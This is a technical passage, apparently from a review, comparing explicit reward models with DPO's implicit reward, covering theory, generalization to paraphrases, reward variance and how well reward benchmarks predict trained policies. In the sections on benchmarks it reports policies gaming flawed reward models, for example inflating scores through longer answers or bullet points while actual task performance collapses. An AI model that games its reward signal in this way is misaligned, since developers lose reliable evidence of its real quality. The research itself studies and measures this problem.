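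On this dataset, reward-labeled DPO from the starting model only roughly matched offline DPO. The researchers find this unsurprising, since the reward model was relabeling the kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labeled. Still, the result suggests that much of the original gap came from training on the starting model's own summaries instead of other models' summaries. If learning a reward first explained the whole gap, reward-labeled DPO should have outperformed offline DPO here too. The second stage, in which the finished DPO policy wrote new summaries and trained on the reward model's rankings of them, still improved the policy, so that gain does not require varied human data.

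The last of the five hypotheses is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar outputs. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring summaries with the same network: an explicit reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and an implicit reward without the reference model, which is the log-probability of the summary. The explicit model predicted held-out human comparisons best, and DPO's implicit reward predicted them worst. The three ranked in the same order in best-of-*n* sampling as *n* grew, whether the summaries came from the starting model or from the DPO policy. The hypothesis therefore describes the results correctly, but it doesn't explain why the explicit model was already better on familiar data.

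The best-of-n test also showed that a DPO policy can improve its output without an explicit reward model by using its implicit reward to choose among its own samples, but the explicit model chose better samples.

### Learning a simple judge first

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation that starts from the generation-verification gap. Suppose a fairly simple rule can judge summaries, but the policy that writes the best ones is complicated. Fitting a reward model then means finding the simple rule, and reinforcement learning finds the policy that is optimal under it. Together, these steps search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search all policies, including many that fit the labels but aren't optimal for any simple reward.

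Learning takes fewer labels when there are fewer candidates to search. In a standard bound from learning theory, the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If there were 2²⁰ simple rewards and 2⁶⁰ policies, for example, searching the policies directly would need three times as many labels as searching the rewards.

This argument has a weakness when the two networks are the same size, because they can then express equally many functions. Swamy and colleagues answer that neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions first, even when they could express much more complicated ones. They cite several theories of why, without committing to one. A large reward model can therefore behave as if it were choosing from a small set of functions.

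They also prove a theorem that makes the idea precise. It concerns the reward function that best fits the comparisons within any given set of simple reward functions. Under two assumptions about what the networks can express, reinforcement learning on that reward function produces the same policy as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons, provided the direct fit searches only among policies that are optimal for a reward in the set. A direct method could thus match the reward model by imposing the same restriction, but nobody knows a convenient way to impose it except by learning a simple reward first.

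For summarization, Swamy and colleagues' evidence that judging is simpler comes from varying the reward model's size. Best-of-n sampling worked nearly as well with a reward model much smaller than the policy as with one of the same size, and a much larger one gave no noticeable improvement. This fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that a 70-billion-parameter reward model added little. But Swamy and colleagues drew their samples at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model mostly choose its most probable words. The 25 summaries of a post would often have been similar, so a better reward model would have had little room to improve the selection.

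### Two-word summaries and word-overlap rewards

If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of a reward model should disappear on tasks where writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested whether a reward model could improve a finished DPO policy on two such tasks.

In one experiment, the policy had to summarize each post in two words. For a one-word answer, the best policy can be calculated directly from the scores, by taking exp(score) for every word and dividing by the total, because there is no later text to plan for. Two-word summaries come close to this case. GPT-4o wrote and ranked pairs of them, and both DPO and the reward model were trained on these pairs. The second stage of training then improved the win rate by only about 1 point. With 6,000 test posts, each win rate had a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the improvement could easily be noise.

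The other task made summaries harder to judge instead of easier to write. The true score was ROUGE-L, which rewards a summary for containing the words of a human-written summary in the same order. Computing it requires knowing the human-written summary for each post, and a policy that knew this summary could simply copy it. The reward model produced no improvement on this task. An extra pass of offline DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

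These results are the best evidence for the hypothesis because Swamy and colleagues used it to predict them, but they don't rule out other explanations. A reward model that hasn't memorized the human-written summaries can only estimate ROUGE-L, and training on poor estimates would not help a policy whether or not the hypothesis is true. The two-word task had no check, like the extra pass of DPO, that there was room for improvement.

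The gap of 10 to 12 points is also hard to interpret. The hypothesis implies that the gap would disappear with unlimited labels, because they would completely determine the best policy, but it stayed constant as the amount of data grew. Swamy and colleagues conclude that summarization needs far more labels than the dataset contains. They may be right, but the experiment cannot rule out a gap that would never close.

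### What a policy has to learn for each word

Shi and colleagues offer a more concrete reason why the policy's task is harder. A reward model reads a finished summary and gives it a score. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its first choice must already reflect how the rest of the summary is likely to turn out. The best policy under the KL-penalized objective chooses each token *y_t* in proportion to

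$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{q^*(y_t)/\beta}$$

where *y_<t* is the text so far and *q\** is the value of the token in that context. For the last token, *q\** is simply the score *r* of the finished summary. For any earlier token it depends on the values of the possible next tokens *s*:

$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(s)/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose a summary has two words and β is 1. After a certain first word, the reference model completes the summary well 10% of the time, for a score of 2, and badly 90% of the time, for a score of 0. The value of the first word is log(0.1 × *e*² + 0.9 × 1), or 0.49. If the reference model completed it well half the time, the value would be log(0.5 × *e*² + 0.5 × 1), or 1.43. People's opinions of the finished summaries and the scores a reward model has to learn are the same in both cases. The policy's target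 changes because it depends on both the scores and the reference model's probabilities.

These values don't appear directly in DPO's loss. The policy's log-ratio for the first word contains +0.49 and its log-ratio for a good second word contains 2 − 0.49, so the 0.49 cancels when the two are added. The labels therefore indicate only whether the whole summary was good, and the network has to learn how to divide the credit among the words.

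Swamy and colleagues make the same point in other terms. A simple formula converts the token values into the policy, and the values can be recovered from the policy, but computing either from the reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO therefore learns something equivalent to the policy, even though that quantity is called a reward in its derivation.

### When the reward model or the policy falls short

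A network of a given size is less likely to be able to express a harder target. Shi and colleagues analyze what happens when it can't, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization so that only the limits of the reward model and policy networks matter. They judge policies by the true score minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model express the true scores? | Can the policy network express the best policy? | Result |
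|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | The reward-model route is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better; online DPO doesn't always catch up |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the best policy; the reward-model route may not |
| No | No, and both networks can express the same scores | The two routes tie; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one network is more expressive than the other | Either route can win |

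Gopalan and colleagues' three-output example, in which DPO made the policy worse, belongs in the second row. In the third row, the reward model is the bottleneck because its errors carry over to a policy network that could have learned the right behavior directly from the labels. In the last row, making either the reward model or the policy network more expressive does not guarantee a better policy.

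Online DPO has an extra advantage in this analysis because it receives true preferences on new outputs. The entries that mention it therefore don't compare methods with equal label budgets.

Shi and colleagues checked the pattern with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness scorer for the true scores. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its scoring layer and last block. Reinforcement learning did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

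The table does not support premise 3 in general, because it has a row for each outcome. The premise holds only if real systems fall mostly in the second row. Shi and colleagues argue that they do, because token values are harder to express than scores. They note that developers often get acceptable results from a small reward model but cannot make the policy very small. Their argument is plausible, though a policy also has to be large for other reasons, such as storing facts and producing fluent text.

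### How many labels a simple reward could save

With limited data, a harder target can also require more labels, even if the network can express it. Shi and colleagues prove this for an artificial task in which the policy writes two tokens. Each token has *d* numerical features, and the reward for the first token depends on only *k* of them. The reward is **sparse** when *k* is much smaller than *d*. Real preferences might be sparse too. A person choosing a phone may care about price and the camera and ignore dozens of other attributes.

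The value of the first token includes the expected effect of the second, and that effect can depend on all *d* features. A sparse reward then turns into a dense policy. After *n* comparisons, the squared errors in the predicted score gaps are on the order of

$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

The ratio of the two is *d* / (*k* log *d*), and if the constants are equal, DPO needs more labels by this factor to reach the same error. The saving depends on how sparse rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a figure of 4.2% to 7.5% for *k*/*d*. For *d* = 4,096, a typical width for a language model's internal state, the natural logarithm is 8.3, so the ratio is 1 / (0.042 × 8.3), or 2.9, at the lower figure and 1 / (0.075 × 8.3), or 1.6, at the higher one. That is a useful saving, but far smaller than the phrase "*k* much smaller than *d*" suggests.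 At this width, the formula gives no saving once 12% of the features matter.

The sparsity figures come from Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. They took a one-billion-parameter Llama model with 2,048 features, froze everything except a new scoring layer, and added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The fitted layer used 4.2% to 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons, and 7.2% to 7.5% with 3,200. These percentages measure how many features the penalty kept, not how many features human preferences depend on. The percentages also rose with more data, so the saving may shrink as labels become plentiful.

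Yao and colleagues prove that the best possible error for a sparse reward is on the order of *k* log(*d*/*k*) / *n*. This sharper rate would increase the saving to about 5 to 7.5 times, but the method they show to reach it has to try every set of *k* features. For *d* = 4,096 and 4.2% sparsity, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ such sets. Shi and colleagues' faster rate depends on the same kind of search.

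For a method that a computer can run in practice, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound on the order of √(*k* log *d* / *n*). Their proof that DPO can do no better than *d*/*n* requires at least about *d*² comparisons, or 17 million for *d* = 4,096. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000. With 17 million comparisons, the error bound for the practical reward model would be 38 to 51 times larger than the one for DPO, again ignoring constants. Yao and colleagues prove an error bound on the order of *k* log *d* / *n* for a practical method, but only if the features in the data don't overlap too much.

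Other assumptions limit the result. Shi and colleagues assume that the part of the reward concerning the second token is already known, and their main theorems don't extend directly to three or more tokens. They also point out that the two methods need the same number of labels in a simpler model whose features describe whole responses instead of tokens. Most importantly, the saving requires a fitting method that favors sparse solutions, and developers usually fit reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Adding Yao and colleagues' penalty improved accuracy by at least 3% when only the scoring layer was trained, but by only 0.9% when the whole network was. Perhaps ordinary training already finds fairly simple rewards, as Swamy and colleagues suppose, but neither theorem shows this.

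Shi and colleagues' own experiment is closer to practice. They used 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer, to train one copy of GPT-2 Large as an explicit reward model and another with DPO. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data. As the number of labels fell, the explicit model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of preference. Neither copy used a method designed for sparse rewards, so the result supports the theory's direction but does not test its rates. The experiment also compares only how the two models score responses, not the policies that would result.

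### The number of things each model must estimate

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier compared the two routes without assuming sparsity. In their analysis, the reward is a weighted sum of *d_R* features and the policy's log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of *d_P* features. They ask how far the resulting policy's average true score falls short of the best possible, without subtracting a KL penalty. Leaving aside the effect of the penalty on each policy, the shortfalls are on the order of

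$$\text{reward model: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

DPO's shortfall shrinks faster as *n* grows, and if both models have *d* features, it becomes the smaller of the two once *n* exceeds *d*/β². For *d* = 4,096, this takes about 4,100 comparisons with β = 1, but 410,000 with β = 0.1 and 1.6 million with the β of 0.05 that Swamy and colleagues used. A larger β lowers this threshold, but it also holds the policy close to the reference model and keeps it from reaching the highest scores.

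Nika and colleagues find that DPO does best when β shrinks in proportion to √(*d_P*/*n*). Its shortfall is then on the order of √(*d_P*/*n*), which has the same form as the reward model's and differs only in the number of features. If the policy needs 4,000 features and the reward 1,000, DPO needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. This is a simpler version of the generation-verification argument, and it holds only if policies need more features than rewards.

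Nika and colleagues think the numbers may be similar when a system gives a single answer to each prompt. They expect a larger difference in tasks with many connected steps, where a policy must account for how each action affects later ones. Swamy and colleagues likewise expect reward models to be more valuable for long conversations and for agents. But in Shi and colleagues' analysis, even a single summary is a task with many steps, because the policy writes it token by token.

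The two theoretical papers agree that a poor reward model is a danger. If no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, Nika and colleagues' bound for the reward-model route includes an error that more data doesn't remove. DPO can reduce the corresponding error by lowering β as data accumulates, if its policy can express the best behavior. The papers differ on what happens when both methods have the same number of features. Nika and colleagues give both the same rate after tuning β, but Shi and colleagues find that the reward model has an advantage if the reward is sparse and the fitting method uses that sparsity.

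### Checking a cycle without finding one

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the network's need to learn to write good outputs as well as recognize them is not a general explanation for why DPO's implicit reward ranks outputs poorly. That explanation is intuitive, and all the arguments above support it.

They chose a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link. No known method finds such a route quickly in every large network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

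Razin and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter Pythia model descriptions of networks, each with a correct route and an incorrect one. They trained one copy as an explicit reward model and another as an implicit one, using the same comparisons and loss.

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
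| Correct routes generated | Not applicable | None |

The policy behind the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones almost perfectly, slightly better than the explicit model did. But it never generated a correct route, even for the networks it had trained on.

This is possible because an implicit reward measures how much more probable an output has become since training began, rather than how probable it is now. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the reference model writes a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy might still need almost seven billion attempts to write one.

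A policy may also have an easy way to solve the ranking task. Every incorrect route in the data visits all the points, so it must contain at least one step between unlinked points. A policy could rank the pairs by making such steps less probable, without knowing which legal steps lead to a complete cycle or learning the exact token values in Shi and colleagues' formula. So even if the ideal policy is complicated, a policy that falls well short of it could still rank the pairs accurately.

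Swamy and colleagues argued that implicit rewards are less accurate on held-out comparisons because generating is harder to learn than checking. The result refutes this part of their account, since generating is far harder than checking on the Hamiltonian task, yet the implicit reward was no less accurate. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the accuracy gap to implicit rewards relying more on the particular words in a response, and support this with experiments on paraphrases.

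Razin and colleagues do not refute the argument by Swamy and colleagues that learning a reward and then optimizing it leads to a better final policy than fitting the policy directly. They accept that generation-verification gaps may explain such differences. If anything, their policy is an example of a direct fit that learned to recognize good answers without learning to produce them. But they did not train a policy with the explicit reward model, and reinforcement learning might also have failed, because it cannot reinforce correct routes if the policy never writes any.

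The experiment also does not rule out that explicit reward models need fewer labels. Both models fitted the training pairs perfectly and scored close to 100% on new ones, so neither had much room to do better. Shi and colleagues found their difference when labels were scarce. Razin and colleagues separately object to the theory behind that difference because its proof needs an unusual form of reward model and a fitting method tailored to one particular true reward.

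A more direct test would be to start with a policy that occasionally finds a correct route, train one copy of it with each method on the same limited set of comparisons, and count the correct routes each copy writes.

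## How reward models score outputs that nobody rated

Premise 2 is that a reward model's scores for outputs nobody rated are good enough to train on. Whether this holds depends on how an unrated output differs from the rated ones. It may be a new answer of a familiar kind, such as a summary of another Reddit post, or a rewording of a rated answer. It may also come from a new subject area, as when a reward model trained on everyday chat scores a solution to an algebra problem. Outputs that training has selected for their high scores are a separate problem, because the selection favors whatever the reward model overrates.

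DPO's implicit reward can also score unrated outputs, so a separate reward model is worth having only if its scores generalize better. Swamy and colleagues found that they do on familiar kinds of answers, and Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit reward's reliance on particular words.

### What one comparison teaches about other answers

A language model converts a text into an internal list of numbers, called the text's **hidden representation**, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A reward model and a policy differ only in the last layer, which reads this list. To keep the algebra manageable, Razin and colleagues assume that only the last layer is trained, and work out how training on one comparison changes the score of another answer.

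For an explicit reward model, the last layer is a list of weights. The score is the sum of the products of the weights and the numbers in the hidden representation. Lambert notes that the representation often comes from the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole response. Write *h⁺* and *h⁻* for the representations of the preferred and rejected answers, and *h* for that of the other answer. One training step changes the other answer's score by

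$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\; h \cdot (h^{+} - h^{-})$$

where η is the learning rate and *g* is the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong choice. The score rises if *h* lines up better with the preferred answer than with the rejected one. The wording matters only through its effect on *h*.

Suppose a prompt asks for agreement with a statement, and the labeler prefers "yes" to "no". Let the representations be (1, 1) for "yes", (−1, 1) for "no", (0.9, 0.5) for "sure" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "nope". Then *h⁺* − *h⁻* is (2, 0), so the score of "sure" rises by 1.8 times η*g* and the score of "nope" falls by 1.6 times η*g*. Both changes fit the labeler's preference for agreement, even though neither word appeared in a comparison.

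The implicit reward behaves differently because a policy's last layer has a separate list of weights for each token. The training step changes only the lists for "yes" and "no". The probabilities of "sure" and "nope" move only because all the probabilities must sum to one. If the policy starts at 40% for "yes" and 30% for "no", then in suitable units the log-probability of "yes" rises by 0.9, "no" falls by 1.1, and every other word falls by 0.1. So "sure", a paraphrase of the preferred answer, loses exactly as much reward as "nope", a paraphrase of the rejected one. Razin and colleagues prove that with one-token answers, an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on answers whose tokens never appeared in training, however good the hidden representations are.

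With longer answers, the result can be worse than guessing. The change in reward is then a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from the other answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two preceding contexts, multiplied by a coefficient. For token *a* in the other answer and token *b* in the preferred answer, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] \;-\; p_b(a) \;-\; p_a(b) \;+\; \sum_v p_a(v)\,p_b(v)$$

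where *p_a* and *p_b* are the policy's next-token probabilities at the places where *a* and *b* occur, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose that at both places the policy gives 45% to "agree", 45% to "concur" and 10% to a third word. The final sum is then 0.415. If both answers use "agree", ρ is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.415, or +0.515. If the other answer uses "concur", ρ is −0.485. Training on "agree" therefore pushes "concur" down almost as hard as it pushes "agree" up. For the third word ρ is only −0.135, so the closest substitute suffers most, because it competes for the same place in the sentence. Terms from the rejected answer have the opposite sign, so the same step can raise the reward of a paraphrased bad answer.

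### Rewording and changes of subject

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with every layer trainable. Their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers expressing agreement, which they treated as preferred, and four expressing disagreement. They used the same data to train both an explicit and an implicit reward model, starting from each of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

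Both the explicit and the implicit reward models ranked the original answers perfectly, even for new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The implicit models almost always scored paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement, as expected from the negative coefficients. The experiment was designed to be an extreme case, since a model can fit eight fixed answers by memorizing their wording.

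A more realistic test used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and two training sets. UltraFeedback contains chat responses rated by GPT-4, and RewardMATH pairs right and wrong solutions to math problems. The table gives the average share of pairs that each kind of model ranked correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
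| UltraFeedback | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New solutions from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math solutions from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The math results support the theory most clearly. Two models equally accurate on familiar solutions differed by 47 points in accuracy on solutions from another source. In chat, the explicit models were ahead on both new and reworded responses, although rewording lowered their accuracy more (8.7 points against 4.4). Razin and colleagues attribute the lead on new responses to the same cause, since an unseen response resembles the training responses more in meaning than in wording.

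When reward models trained on chat were tested on math and code, the result reversed, and implicit models were almost 10 points more accurate than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues did not establish why. Models of both kinds trained on math were close to chance on chat and code. Explicit reward models are therefore more accurate on familiar content in new words, but they have no general advantage on unfamiliar material.

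The researchers also tried to close the gap by removing other differences between the two kinds of model. They trained explicit models on the representations of every token in the response instead of just the last one, and implicit models without the reference model. Neither change explained the gap.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) reported this problem earlier in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets, then tested each on that dataset and five others. On familiar data, the explicit reward model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons, close to a tie. On the other datasets it won over 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

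Lin and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. The explicit model stayed ahead when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, and when a different language model wrote the responses. These results don't necessarily conflict with the reversal on math and code, because the tests changed the source of the text more than the subject. Summarizing a news article is still summarizing, and most of their other datasets contain general requests too.

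Better scores also led to a better policy. Starting from a 2-billion-parameter DPO policy, Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO, using one of the two scorers to label the new responses. After two rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion.

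### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, not by how much. That is enough for best-of-n sampling, where a reward model that ranks the samples perfectly always picks the best one. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, because they set the size of each update.

Suppose a policy writes summaries A, B and C equally often, where A is the best and C the worst. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which is the right order. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly puts C above B. A scores 0.01 above the average with the accurate model and 0.5 above it with the inaccurate one, so training with the inaccurate model reinforces A 50 times as strongly.

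Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the **reward variance**, the variance of the scores across the policy's own outputs for a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The researchers prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least on the order of V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward model's scores. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold, however accurately the model ranks outputs. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so they put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on that scale, a reward model can have low variance if it gives different scores to outputs the policy rarely writes but similar scores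 to those the policy writes often.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of several reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. They trained their own reward models on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and outputs from UltraFeedback. They also built an artificial one by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

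| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first few passes through the data, even training on the true reward was slower than training on one of the learned rewards. On UltraFeedback, after one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model with squeezed scores and isn't evidence that accuracy does harm. An average of variance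 and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer runs, the policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

The table also shows that testing a reward model on other models' outputs can be misleading. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback is the best of the three learned models on UltraFeedback pairs but the worst at ranking the policy's own outputs. Policies trained with reward models of this kind performed poorly.

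In another experiment with four public reward models, the best one to train with depended on the policy. One model's scores had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised those scores the most. But the model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

Explicit reward models have a second advantage over implicit ones, which is that they leave a wider gap between the scores of two responses. On new chat responses in the UltraFeedback test, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Explicit models also had the wider gaps in every other category.

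### Benchmark scores and the policies that result

Training a policy with every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually choose one by its benchmark score. A benchmark is a set of prompts with good and bad responses, and the score is the share of prompts for which the reward model ranks the good responses above the bad ones. Researchers have tested how well these scores predict the trained policy's performance.

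Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the check with the most direct human evidence in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine leading reward models rank responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each set of rankings. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the results. The best policy had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap that means the best would win about 56% of votes between them. The untrained model had a rating of 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over it.

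Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human comparisons predicted these ratings best of the measures they tried, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's score on its weakest categories predicted them slightly better than its average score, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. Scores on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with the ratings among these top models. The study covered only nine reward models, one starting policy and a single round of DPO on outputs from the starting model, so the exact figures could easily change in other settings.

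*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 sampling results on seven other tests. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that better benchmark scores went with larger best-of-n gains in code and math.

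The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a DPO policy trained on the same preference data as their reward models averaged 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the level of DPO. This fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that a much larger reward model added little, and it suggests that "well enough" in premise 2 can be an easy standard to meet.

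The exceptions were top-scoring reward models that didn't match the training setup. Some had started from a different version of the language model than the policy, and others had been trained on different prompts. Policies trained with them did significantly worse. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished network.

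Reward model size can matter more than Ivison and colleagues' result implies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model produced a better policy than training with a 7-billion-parameter one. The policy trained with the smaller model raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers. A higher RewardBench score did not guarantee a better policy.

Benchmarks can also fail to show why a reward model makes its choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before picking a winner. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The paper then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The measured reward climbed steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving at its actual tasks and the other collapsed.

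Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the explanations with reference explanations it had helped write. When the reward model behind the collapse picked the right winner, its explanation missed the real reason 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the benchmark. For the other model, the range was 20% to 40%. A typical mistake was to prefer a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. That rule gives the right answer on the benchmark but stops working once the policy fills every reply with bullet points. Standard reward models don't give explanations, so developers can't check them this way.

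### Errors that slow training and errors that don't

Part of the trouble with ranking accuracy is that it counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which mistakes affect a policy gradient. In their simplest case, each output *y* has an adjustable number that sets its probability, and training raises that number at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

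where *r̄* is the average score of the policy's outputs. An error on an output that the policy almost never writes has little effect, because π(*y*) is close to zero. An error on an output that scores below average is usually harmless too, since the output becomes less probable whether its score is slightly or very low.

A reward model's error can even help training. Suppose the best output has a true score of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else scores −1. The average score is −0.82, so the mediocre output's logit grows at a rate of 0.162 and the best output's at 0.0018. Because its logit grows 89 times as fast, the mediocre output can soon take nearly all the probability, after which progress towards the best one is extremely slow. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves straight towards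 the best one. For the same reason, giving a middling score to a bad but common output is harmful, even if the best output still scores higher.

Shang and colleagues used this to correct ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and used ArmoRM as the true reward. The harm-aware version usually predicted gains in that reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores are more closely related to best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

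A more promising approach is to drop the general ranking of reward models and forecast what a particular one will do to a particular policy. Early in training, the change in the average of any quantity *q*, such as length or true quality, is roughly

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[q] \approx \kappa\, \mathrm{Cov}(q, r)$$

where the covariance is taken over the policy's own responses to each prompt and κ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Covariance is the correlation between *q* and the score multiplied by the spread of each. If *q* is true quality, the formula combines the two requirements from Razin, Wang and colleagues' experiment: the scores must track quality, and they must differ enough from one response to the next.

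Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the formula on eight edited versions of a reward model, which gave more or less credit for features such as headings, list markers and closing summaries. They trained six 1.7-billion-parameter policies with each version. Before any of these runs, they calculated the forecasts from 16 responses by each policy to each of 200 prompts. They excluded two edits that made responses run to the length limit. For the other six, the forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which they agreed across the policies, and they explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps.

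Forecasts of quality did not last as long. Wang and colleagues used two stronger reward models to estimate true quality, and their predicted ranking of the edits by effect on quality had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual ranking over the first 30 steps. They also ranked the edits by how far the original reward model would overrate the policy's responses. That forecast had a correlation of 0.94 over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the order had reversed. Three upgrades of the kind developers make in practice kept their order. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the covariance partway through training, they found that some incentives had grown or changed sign because the policy was by then writing different responses. A developer who relies on such forecasts would need to draw new samples and repeat the calculation as training proceeds.

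## What the same number of human labels buys under each method

Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiment is the most direct test so far of which method produces the best policy from a fixed number of labels. The reward model kept its advantage at every amount of data, but the labels came from a fixed dataset. Developers can also choose which outputs people judge and when, and these choices may matter as much as the method.

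### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison gives every method the same number of human labels, including any used to train a scorer or prepare the starting policy. It also uses the same prompts, starting model and model size for each method, and tunes each with similar effort. Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to this standard in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a study of how to choose pairs for labeling. They fix the prompts, the starting model, the way the policy generates responses and the amount of training, and vary only the judge and the rule for choosing pairs.

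Compute belongs in a separate column because a method can use fewer labels by generating and scoring more text. The training time that is spent waiting for labels also belongs in a separate column.

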